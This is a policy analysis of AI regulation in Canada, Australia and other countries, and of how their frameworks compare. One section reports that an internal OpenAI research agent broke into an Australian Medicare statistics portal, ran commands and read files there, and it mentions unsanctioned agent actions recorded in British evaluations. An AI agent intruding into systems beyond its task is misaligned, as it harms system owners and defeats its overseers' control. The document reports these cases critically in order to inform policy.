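Prorogation ended Canada's bill, AIDA. It is harder to explain why the bill, introduced in June 2022, was still in committee two and a half years later, but poor preparation was part of the reason. The government consulted the public very little before introducing it, left its central definition blank, and proposed extensive changes 17 months later. Civil society groups asked ministers to withdraw the bill and start again, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others wanted Parliament to pass it quickly and improve it later. A dispute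 over government documents also blocked most business in the House from the autumn of 2024. A clearer bill might have passed before then.

The Canadian government chose not to bring AIDA back. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, after the April election. In June 2025 Solomon said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. He also argued that constraints would be hard to impose when the United States and China did not want any. Competitiveness is therefore a documented reason for Canada's policy after AIDA lapsed, but not for the lapse itself.

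In Australia, the best-documented influence is the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In an interim report of August 2025, it recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws for gaps, and passing AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, but did not show that the guardrails would have prevented most of that gain. Its legal argument was stronger, because if discrimination law already covers a biased hiring tool, a second law only adds paperwork unless it makes the company look for the bias earlier. The guardrails would have done that, but they would also have covered so much harmless software that a review was reasonable.

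The responsible ministers changed in both countries, but the party in power did not. Trudeau and Carney are both Liberals, and Labor won the Australian election of May 2025 with a larger majority. Husic lost the industry portfolio after that election because of factional politics within his party rather than AI policy, and he later criticised the abandonment of the guardrails. The guardrails probably suffered from losing their main supporter in the cabinet, but his successor, Tim Ayres, might have accepted the commission's advice anyway.

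American pressure is the most popular explanation, but it is one of the hardest to prove. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies. In June, Canada dropped its digital services tax within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it. This shows how much influence Washington had over Canadian technology policy, but it concerned a tax rather than AI regulation. AIDA had lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, so the pressure could only have discouraged the government from reviving it. No public document appears to connect Australia's decision with an American demand. The most direct evidence of American influence is the Guardian's report on why Britain delayed its bill.

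The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 probably had less influence on these decisions. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, but Canada and Australia both signed it. The summit came after AIDA had lapsed and almost ten months before Australia's plan. It made dropping a bill more respectable, because many other governments were retreating too, but there is no evidence that it settled either decision. South Korea, where the Act was already law, kept its rules and deferred enforcement instead.

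### Australia's change of course in July 2026

The Australian government began returning to legislation before it knew about the Medicare breach. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI, which Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a significant change of policy. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, which would include rules on data centres' energy use and on paying Australian creative workers whose material AI companies use.

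In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to keep Australians safe and to protect working conditions and the environment. On national security, the government would also treat AI as a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and respond to its misuse by extremists, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

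Ministers also published a list of AI safety priorities that month. The Australian Attorney-General's Department lists privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection and a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm proactively. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed interest but said that most of these were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or even years, and that they did not fit well under AI safety. The criticism was fair, since privacy reform is useful but would not require a developer to check whether its AI agent could break into a government server.

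### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article is based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

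| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
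| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, because the break-in happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

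OpenAI told the agency that the agent could run instructions on the server without an account or password, and that it had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access. The known harm was therefore limited, but this conclusion rests on OpenAI's own review.

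OpenAI and Services Australia were both slow. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then took about another four weeks to report it. It sent the report to a public address for tips about security flaws, where nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The flaw was also the agency's own, and a human hacker could presumably have found the same way in, so rules for AI developers would solve only part of the problem.

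### The review, the committee and the six duties

The government ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes two of them: that the government consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that it consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Albanese accepted all 18 on 10 November. Accepting these two committed the government only to considering the rules, but the plan announced that day promised to make reporting compulsory.

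A parliamentary committee set up in August had already asked for more in an October letter to Albanese. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. A developer could avoid that condition by training its models in another country. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee for the breach and supported compulsory incident reporting.

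Albanese's statement of 10 November, *New Australian AI safety and security protections*, announced duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counts six. White and Xinhua between them describe five requirements:

- assess risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
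- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- keep disclosing the company's safety and security framework.

White also mentions additional cybersecurity safeguards, which could be the sixth duty or part of the security controls.

These duties are stronger than South Korea's in two respects. Companies would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, and the security duty would expressly apply during development.

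The announcement omits most of the details that would determine how well the duties work. According to EconoTimes, the government defines "frontier AI companies" as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, but accounts of the plan give no computing threshold. They also do not specify who would choose the evaluators, whether evaluation must come before release, what level of risk would be unacceptable or whether the regulator could stop a launch. If the law is loosely written, a company could comply by hiring a sympathetic evaluator after releasing a model.

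The law's limited reach is another difficulty. The standards would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to AP's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Australia could withhold a licence to operate from OpenAI, which does business there. But a company with no Australian customers does not need a licence, and its agents could still attack Australian websites from abroad.

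### Whether there is a date for the bill

Reports of the timetable differ mainly because they cover different announcements. In July, Information Age reported that legislation for the national standards was expected in early 2027. On 10 November, EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for legislation on the six duties. On 1 December, Information Age again gave 2027 as the year for dedicated AI safety legislation, but did not give a month.

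The government may put the six frontier duties into the standards bill or introduce them separately. Early 2027 is therefore best read as the expected date for the July programme, and nothing published since commits the government to the same date for the frontier duties. A separate bill would keep these duties separate from the July programme's rules on copyright, which also complicated Britain's bill.

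### Would the rules have caught the breach?

The rules that Canada and Australia abandoned would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach, even if they had been in force in Australia. AIDA's assessment duties applied only to high-impact systems, and an internal research agent does not fit easily into any of the seven classes that Champagne proposed. The act's reporting duty required material harm, and copying non-public files from a statistics website might not count if the files contained nothing about individuals.

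Australia's guardrails come a little closer because they covered general-purpose models and required testing. But they were built around products that companies put on the market, and the agent was internal. It also lacked safeguards that related public systems had.

The November plan fits the incident much better, since controls during development might have kept the agent off outside websites. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet.

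Incident reporting would have helped less than the announcement suggests. Under a 24-hour deadline like South Korea's, OpenAI would have had to report by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did but almost eight weeks after the break-in. It would not have missed a deadline during those eight weeks because it had not noticed what its agent had done. A company that monitors its agents badly would therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors them well. Australia could avoid rewarding poor monitoring by requiring developers to review the activity logs of agents with internet access within a fixed time, such as a week. It should also give companies a single address for urgent reports and have staff check it at night.

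### Canada's position now

Canada has returned to regulating technology companies, but mostly for reasons other than the risks AIDA addressed. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) quotes two advocates who welcome the bill with reservations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada says its effect depends heavily on details still to be worked out, and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Ottawa to do more about chatbots that flatter their users. The duty to act responsibly might imply some assessment of risk, but this is among the details still to be settled.

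The government has also proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission as part of its new privacy legislation. The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The penalty figures match those in AIDA, but the commission would oversee privacy and social media safety. Solomon promised fines in the billions. At 3%, a fine of C$2 billion would require annual revenue of about C$67 billion, so only the largest companies could face one.

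On frontier AI, Canada has focused on diplomacy. In September it joined 19 other countries in calling for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). In October it renewed a partnership with Britain that covers information on frontier risks and possible joint evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

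In November, Canada signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) in Paris alongside other governments and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent evaluation. Canada has no statute that sets such standards for frontier models. Unless it passes one or formally recognises another body's standards, its regulators will have little to enforce against developers.

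On 30 November, the Canadian government reported unauthorised activity in its networks and said it suspected that someone had used AI to help carry it out (AFP, *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack*, 2026). Three days later, Solomon told reporters that the world needed a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). An international board could share warnings and compare tests, but Canada would still need a domestic law to make a company take part.

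### Has the retreat ended?

The break-in was only one reason for Australia's reversal. Albanese had turned towards legislation two months before the government heard of it, and The Straits Times places the November announcement in the context of a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. The breach did change the legislation's focus. In July the most concrete promises concerned data centres and copyright, but by November the government was promising independent evaluation of frontier models.

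The reversal is also only partial, because the six duties would apply only to developers of frontier models. The 2024 guardrails would also have covered a recruiter whose software rejects older applicants or a hospital whose software misjudges urgent cases. For those uses, Australia still relies on existing laws, as it chose to in December 2025, and on whatever comes of the priorities Fraser criticised. Canada likewise has no pending replacement for AIDA's general duty to assess high-impact systems.

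The politics now favour an Australian frontier law. The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and at least one of the companies to be regulated supports compulsory reporting. But the committee also wants to attract the industry. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that it supports, with conditions, more data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia. Developers deciding where to build could use that ambition to bargain for weaker duties. The earlier guardrails also had a minister's support and a published list of requirements in 2024, but they were dropped after an election and an unfavourable economic report.

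## How far the national frameworks have converged

Most governments now describe their AI policy as "risk-based", so similar vocabulary is weak evidence that national rules are becoming more alike. A better test is to compare the four parts of an assessment duty separately. Two countries match on the trigger if the same model or use falls under both sets of rules, and on the content if one assessment would satisfy both. They match on the recipient if a body with similar powers gets the result, and on the consequence if skipping the assessment would cost a company about as much in either country.

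A test of convergence must separate law in force from bills and plans, which do not yet bind companies. It must also count countries that have no risk assessment duty, because two countries that require nothing are as alike as two with identical statutes.

### The seven countries side by side

The entries for Brazil and Australia describe proposals. The last two columns are for reference.

| | South Korea | Japan | Brazil | Singapore | UK | Canada | Australia | EU | California |
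|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Statute | Guidance | Bill | Guidance | Agreements | Voluntary code | Plan | Statute; high-risk duties postponed | Statute |
| Trigger | Compute plus two conditions; listed uses | Any business use | Listed uses; general-purpose AI | Company's choice | Developer's consent | Company's signature | Most advanced models | Compute or designation; listed uses | Compute; revenue for the heaviest duties |
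| Content | Life-cycle risks; effects on rights (effort only) | Mainly criminal misuse | Effects on rights; foreseeable risks | Tests the company selects | Cyber, chemical, biological and control risks | Foreseeable harms | Risks not yet specified | Systemic risks; risks of listed uses | Catastrophic risks |
| Recipient | Ministry, for the largest models | Nobody | Regulators; public gets conclusions | Nobody | AI Security Institute | Nobody | Government, for incidents | AI Office, for the largest models | Public; state emergency office |
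| Consequence | Order, then up to 30 million won | None | Up to R$50 million; suspension | None | None | None | "Significant" penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

Of the seven countries, only South Korea has a law in force that places an AI-specific duty on companies to assess risk. Before its Act took effect in January 2026, none of the seven had such a duty, so the Act made their laws less alike.

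The proposals seem to be converging, most clearly on which models the obligations would apply to. South Korea's Act, Australia's plan, Japan's outline and the bill that Labour promised in Britain all focus on the most capable models. But only South Korea has set a numerical threshold, so it is not yet clear whether the four would cover the same models.

The frameworks agree less on which risks to assess. Japan's outline lists cyberattacks, terrorism and serious disorder caused by unexpected AI behaviour, while the South Korean duty extends to any fundamental right. The frameworks differ most on penalties, which range from none to a percentage of worldwide turnover.

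A larger sample shows much the same pattern. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, coded 382 provisions on general-purpose AI from 19 countries and the EU. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions required anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 90 of the 136 on evaluation provided for self-assessment.

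A long guideline adds more provisions to these counts than a short statute does, and the researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU looks most complete. They stopped collecting data on 30 July 2026, before the Australian and Japanese proposals. In one passage they count Article 30 of the South Korean Act as a binding duty to evaluate models, although that article offers support that developers may decline. Their abstract more accurately states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

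A rule can also have more force in practice than its legal rank suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". That may be true of firms with a long relationship with a ministry, but some businesses refused to cooperate with the Japanese government's AI inquiry.

### One model, one bank, seven countries

Suppose an American developer releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a bank in each country uses it to screen loan applicants. Data protection, discrimination and banking law may apply to the bank in any country, but this example covers only what AI-specific rules add in December 2026.

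In South Korea, the model's compute is three times the legal threshold. If the model is also state of the art and could seriously affect people's lives or rights, the developer must assess and mitigate its risks, monitor incidents and submit the results to MSIT. The bank must check whether its screening is high-impact. If it is, the bank needs a risk management plan, human supervision and the other measures in Article 34, and must make an effort to assess the effects on applicants' rights. The bank could still argue that its staff make the decisions, or that it provides loans rather than AI. During the grace period, MSIT would normally investigate either company only if someone suffered serious harm.

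The bank might also take on the developer's duty, because integrating a model with a high-impact system can transfer responsibility for the model. Read literally, that rule could make a regional bank responsible for assessing a frontier model whose training data it has never seen. MSIT is unlikely to have intended this and could rule it out with a sentence in the guideline.

In Japan, neither company has to assess risks unless a government measure calls for it. Official guidance suggests that both consider criminal misuse, which is largely unrelated to unfair loan decisions.

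Singapore requires no assessment from either company, though the bank could use the government's free testing tools. In Britain, the developer may let the AI Security Institute test the model, but the bank has no equivalent arrangement. Canada has a voluntary code for developers, but a Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues thought it had little influence because major frontier developers had not signed it.

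Neither the developer nor the bank yet has an AI-specific duty to assess risk in Brazil or Australia. Under Brazil's bill, the developer would have to make a preliminary assessment, and the bank's duties would depend on whether credit counts as an essential service. Australia's planned duties would apply to the developer but not the bank, which would remain subject to existing law.

The same developer has firmer duties elsewhere. If it offers the model in the EU, it must evaluate the model and assess systemic risks, because the model's compute is 30 times the EU's threshold. In California, a developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The EU also classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but it has postponed the duties that would apply to the bank.

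A developer that sells worldwide will therefore probably assess the model for severe risks, whatever the law in Canada or Singapore requires. But assessing whether the model could help someone build a weapon would not show whether it gives unfairly low scores to applicants from one district. Outside South Korea, no AI-specific statute in the seven countries requires anyone to check the bank's use of the model for such unfairness.

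Guidance from the bank's supervisor may have more effect. Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators' AI guidance often influences firms in practice because they are already under supervision and expect questions at the next inspection. South Korea's financial guidelines work this way. They apply only to the financial sector, so an employer that used the same model to screen job applicants would not face such questions.

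### What ISO/IEC 42001 makes uniform

An international standard can align companies' work even where laws differ. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide who is responsible for AI, assess its risks and effects on people, choose safeguards, and check regularly that the arrangements work. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. Singapore has mapped its testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001.

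The standard aligns procedures, which are only part of what a duty requires, and leaves each organization to set its own limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two certified banks each find that their loan software approves applicants from one district 5 percentage points less often than otherwise similar applicants from elsewhere. One bank may have set its limit at 3 points and withdraw the software, while the other may have set it at 6 and keep it. Both could keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures.

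ISO/IEC 42001 also has limited legal effect. Sun Gyoo Kang hoped in early 2025 that MSIT would draw on it and the related risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, when it set the methods for the largest models. MSIT's notice on those methods is still a draft. In the EU, only a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal creates a presumption that a company complies with the Act, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet existed for general-purpose models.

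Comparisons based on standards can make national laws look more uniform than they are. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) compares ISO's AI standards with national rules, but it describes Brazil's AI bill as enacted in 2024, when only the Senate had passed it. A reader who relied on that description would wrongly conclude that the bill already binds Brazilian companies.

### What the institutes have tested together

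All seven countries except Brazil belong to a network of government testing bodies, along with the EU, France, Kenya and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

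The network has published results from three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was the trial of cross-border testing that Singapore led with Britain and the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, in which institutes tested whether models' safeguards held across languages and compared a language model's judgments with those of human reviewers.

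The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the design and results in *International joint testing exercise*. In the part that Singapore led, two models acted as agents in about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using about 1,200 software tools. The testers checked whether the agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people reviewed those judgments.

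In their best languages, the two agents passed about 57% and 35% of the safety tests. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the gap is only a rough sign that safeguards work less well when a model can act.

The judge models were also unreliable. One model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%, and in most languages the models' ratings were more lenient. If every disagreement were lenient, a 60% pass rate from the first judge could correspond to 37% from human reviewers. Two countries could then reach opposite conclusions about the same agent if one relied on the judge and the other on human reviewers.

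Britain led the other part, which tested cyberattack skills. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on two public sets of hacking problems and varied the settings. Raising an agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's.

Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. If an agent solved 40 of 100 tasks, faults would have affected between 8 and 24 of its 60 failures, so its score without the faults might have been as high as 64. The true effect was probably smaller, because the agents could have found another way round the faults. Still, regulators who wanted to accept one another's results would first need to agree on equipment and settings as well as tasks.

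The institutes treated the exercise as a study of methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full paper, states that test results were not the main focus. The exercise therefore could not show that a particular product was safe.

The members' roles also differed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's documented role and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling results to designing tasks about fraud and phishing, but the paper found no record that it ran a model. Taking part therefore does not show that an institute could repeat the tests alone, which it would need to do if a developer disputed a finding.

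In July 2026 the members agreed on their first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how evaluators should choose existing tests, elicit a model's full abilities, record the settings and find errors. It excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. Regulators would need all three to decide whether a model that knows some dangerous chemistry is too dangerous to release. Tests of agents are also outside its main scope, although the members plan further work on them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

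The guidance draws heavily on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, and also cites the EU's code of practice and Singapore's starter kit. NIST (2026) noted that the network's emerging consensus reflected much American work, and it promised to keep advocating for US interests there. The US government can therefore influence how other countries test AI while opposing laws that would make testing compulsory.

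Better shared methods will not give the institutes more power. Of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, only the European AI Office could take enforcement action based on its findings.

### One safety framework for every market

Companies may create uniform practice without any agreement between governments. A frontier developer already writes a safety framework for the EU, California and the voluntary Seoul commitments, and could send most of the same document to the South Korean or Australian government.

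Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among scholars about whether AI companies will apply EU requirements in other markets. Christoph (2026) contends that companies can easily vary their compliance by market, because they can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that developers that signed the code would use the European version everywhere because making a separate model for each country would be expensive.

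Both can be right about different measures. If a developer trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons, users in Brazil benefit from the same training, but a filter that runs on the company's servers is easier to switch off by country. A report to the AI Office in Brussels goes to a second regulator only if another law or agreement provides for it. Reuse therefore makes the content of assessments more similar across countries, but it does little to align who receives them and nothing to align the consequences that follow.

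A developer that uses one framework across jurisdictions also has to meet several definitions of risk. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others showing that California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the EU. A careful developer can combine the two lists of risks, but a less careful one may use the narrower list wherever the law allows.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan

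Three other statutes took effect in early 2026: Taiwan's on 14 January, Kazakhstan's on 18 January and Vietnam's on 1 March. They are a useful check on the pattern because their governments had the same foreign laws as models and drafted their own at about the same time.

Vietnam's framework is the strictest. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a provider to classify its own system before putting it into service. If the risk is medium or high, the provider must keep supporting documents and notify the science ministry. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must certify systems on a list set by the prime minister, while providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves.

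A Vietnamese bank that offered a loan tool under its own name would be the provider, even if it had bought the underlying model. The law also covers organisations that use AI in their business, so the bank could not escape it by arguing that it provides only loans. Whether the tool was high-risk would depend on how it could harm people's rights and on the government's detailed rules.

Vietnam's AI law gives deployers an unusual incentive to look for problems that the official checklist omits. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must generally compensate the victim even if everyone followed the rules. The law gives systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply, and the first deadline falls in March 2027.

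Kazakhstan's duty is broader but less detailed. Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires owners of AI systems at every risk level to identify and assess risks throughout a system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to update the assessment at least once a year. The article on risk management does not require owners to send the assessment to anyone, and other laws set the penalties.

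Owners also choose the risk level themselves, as EY (2025) notes. The definition they must apply is odd because it is based on what would happen if the system stopped or malfunctioned. A power grid controller would rank high, but loan software that routinely discriminates without malfunctioning might rank low. The loan software would still need an annual risk assessment. Khamidullina says the law requires an audit for high-risk systems in critical information infrastructure.

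Taiwan's statute, by contrast, has only 20 articles (Stanford FSI, *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*) and imposes no obligations on the private sector, according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*. It does require the digital ministry to produce an internationally aligned way of classifying risk (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The ministry has since issued a first version, which Morrison Foerster lists among Taiwan's AI rules. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that government agencies had until July 2026 to assess the risks of their own AI use.

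The statutes in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan have no computing threshold, so South Korea's use of both computing scale and type of use as criteria remains unusual outside the EU. The three statutes also differ on who receives an assessment. Vietnam requires classification results to be sent to a ministry before launch, Kazakhstan leaves most risk assessments with the owner, and Taiwan requires nothing of private companies.

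### Imitation, competition and incidents

The most familiar explanation for similar AI laws is that countries imitate the EU. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes the "Brussels Effect", Anu Bradford's theory that companies follow European rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to lose. The paper criticises the inference that European rules deserve to spread because they do spread. Legislatures may also copy the EU's text directly. If imitation were the main cause, later laws should share the EU's categories, its training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and its fines based on turnover.

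The frameworks have converged most in their categories. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), Vietnam took many of its concepts from the EU. Kazakhstan's bans on manipulation and social scoring closely resemble European ones. South Korea had at least two models. Sun Gyoo Kang sees similarities between its Act and both the EU's Act and Canada's bill, which was the first to use the term "high-impact".

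Countries have not widely copied the EU's compute threshold or its fines. South Korea set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as California, and its fine is much smaller than the EU's. Apart from South Korea, the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied borrowed the EU's high-risk category for uses but not its separate category for general-purpose models. Copying the text of a law may also achieve little without a regulator able to apply it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports critics' concerns that European rules may not fit the institutions and enforcement capacity of developing countries. Vietnam will face that problem if it lacks enough competent bodies to certify high-risk systems.

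A second theory is that governments compete for investment by regulating less. It predicts that countries will drop or weaken duties when their rivals do, and that the countries most eager to attract AI companies will go furthest. Canada's policy since 2025, Britain's delays, Taiwan's decision to exempt private companies and South Korea's long grace period all fit this theory reasonably well.

The theory fits Vietnam and Kazakhstan less well, since both want AI investment and still passed binding laws. Australia fits even less well, because in November 2026 it promised new duties for frontier developers while trying to attract their data centres. Supporters could answer that a government can compete by keeping fines small as well as by having no law. That is plausible for South Korea, but it makes the theory hard to disprove unless supporters specify in advance how small a fine must be.

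If incidents drive legislation, new rules should follow visible harm and cover the kind of AI that caused it. This theory explains Australia's November plan and part of Japan's change in policy. ZDNet Korea reports that the Australian government justified its safety duties by the need to detect early when agents act outside their instructions. The theory also explains why both countries now focus on frontier developers and leave loan software to existing law.

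The incidents of 2026 cannot explain the South Korean, Vietnamese, Kazakh or Taiwanese statutes, which legislatures had already passed. Nor do they fit the British case well, since the government still has no frontier AI bill even though, according to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's own institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs.

Incidents may also lead countries to adopt different rules. Chatham House researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues argue that serious global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The Medicare breach crossed a border but was too small to be a crisis. Australia first responded with a national plan that had its own regulator, and Japan is drafting separate definitions and penalties.

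Imitation is the best explanation for the frameworks' shared categories, competition for their weak penalties, and incidents for their recent attention to frontier models. Japan's bill will be an early test of these explanations. A compute threshold of 10^26 would match those in California and South Korea, while 10^25 would be the clearest sign yet of European influence on the threshold. If the government leaves the figure to a later regulation, the safety law could pass before Japanese developers know which models it covers.
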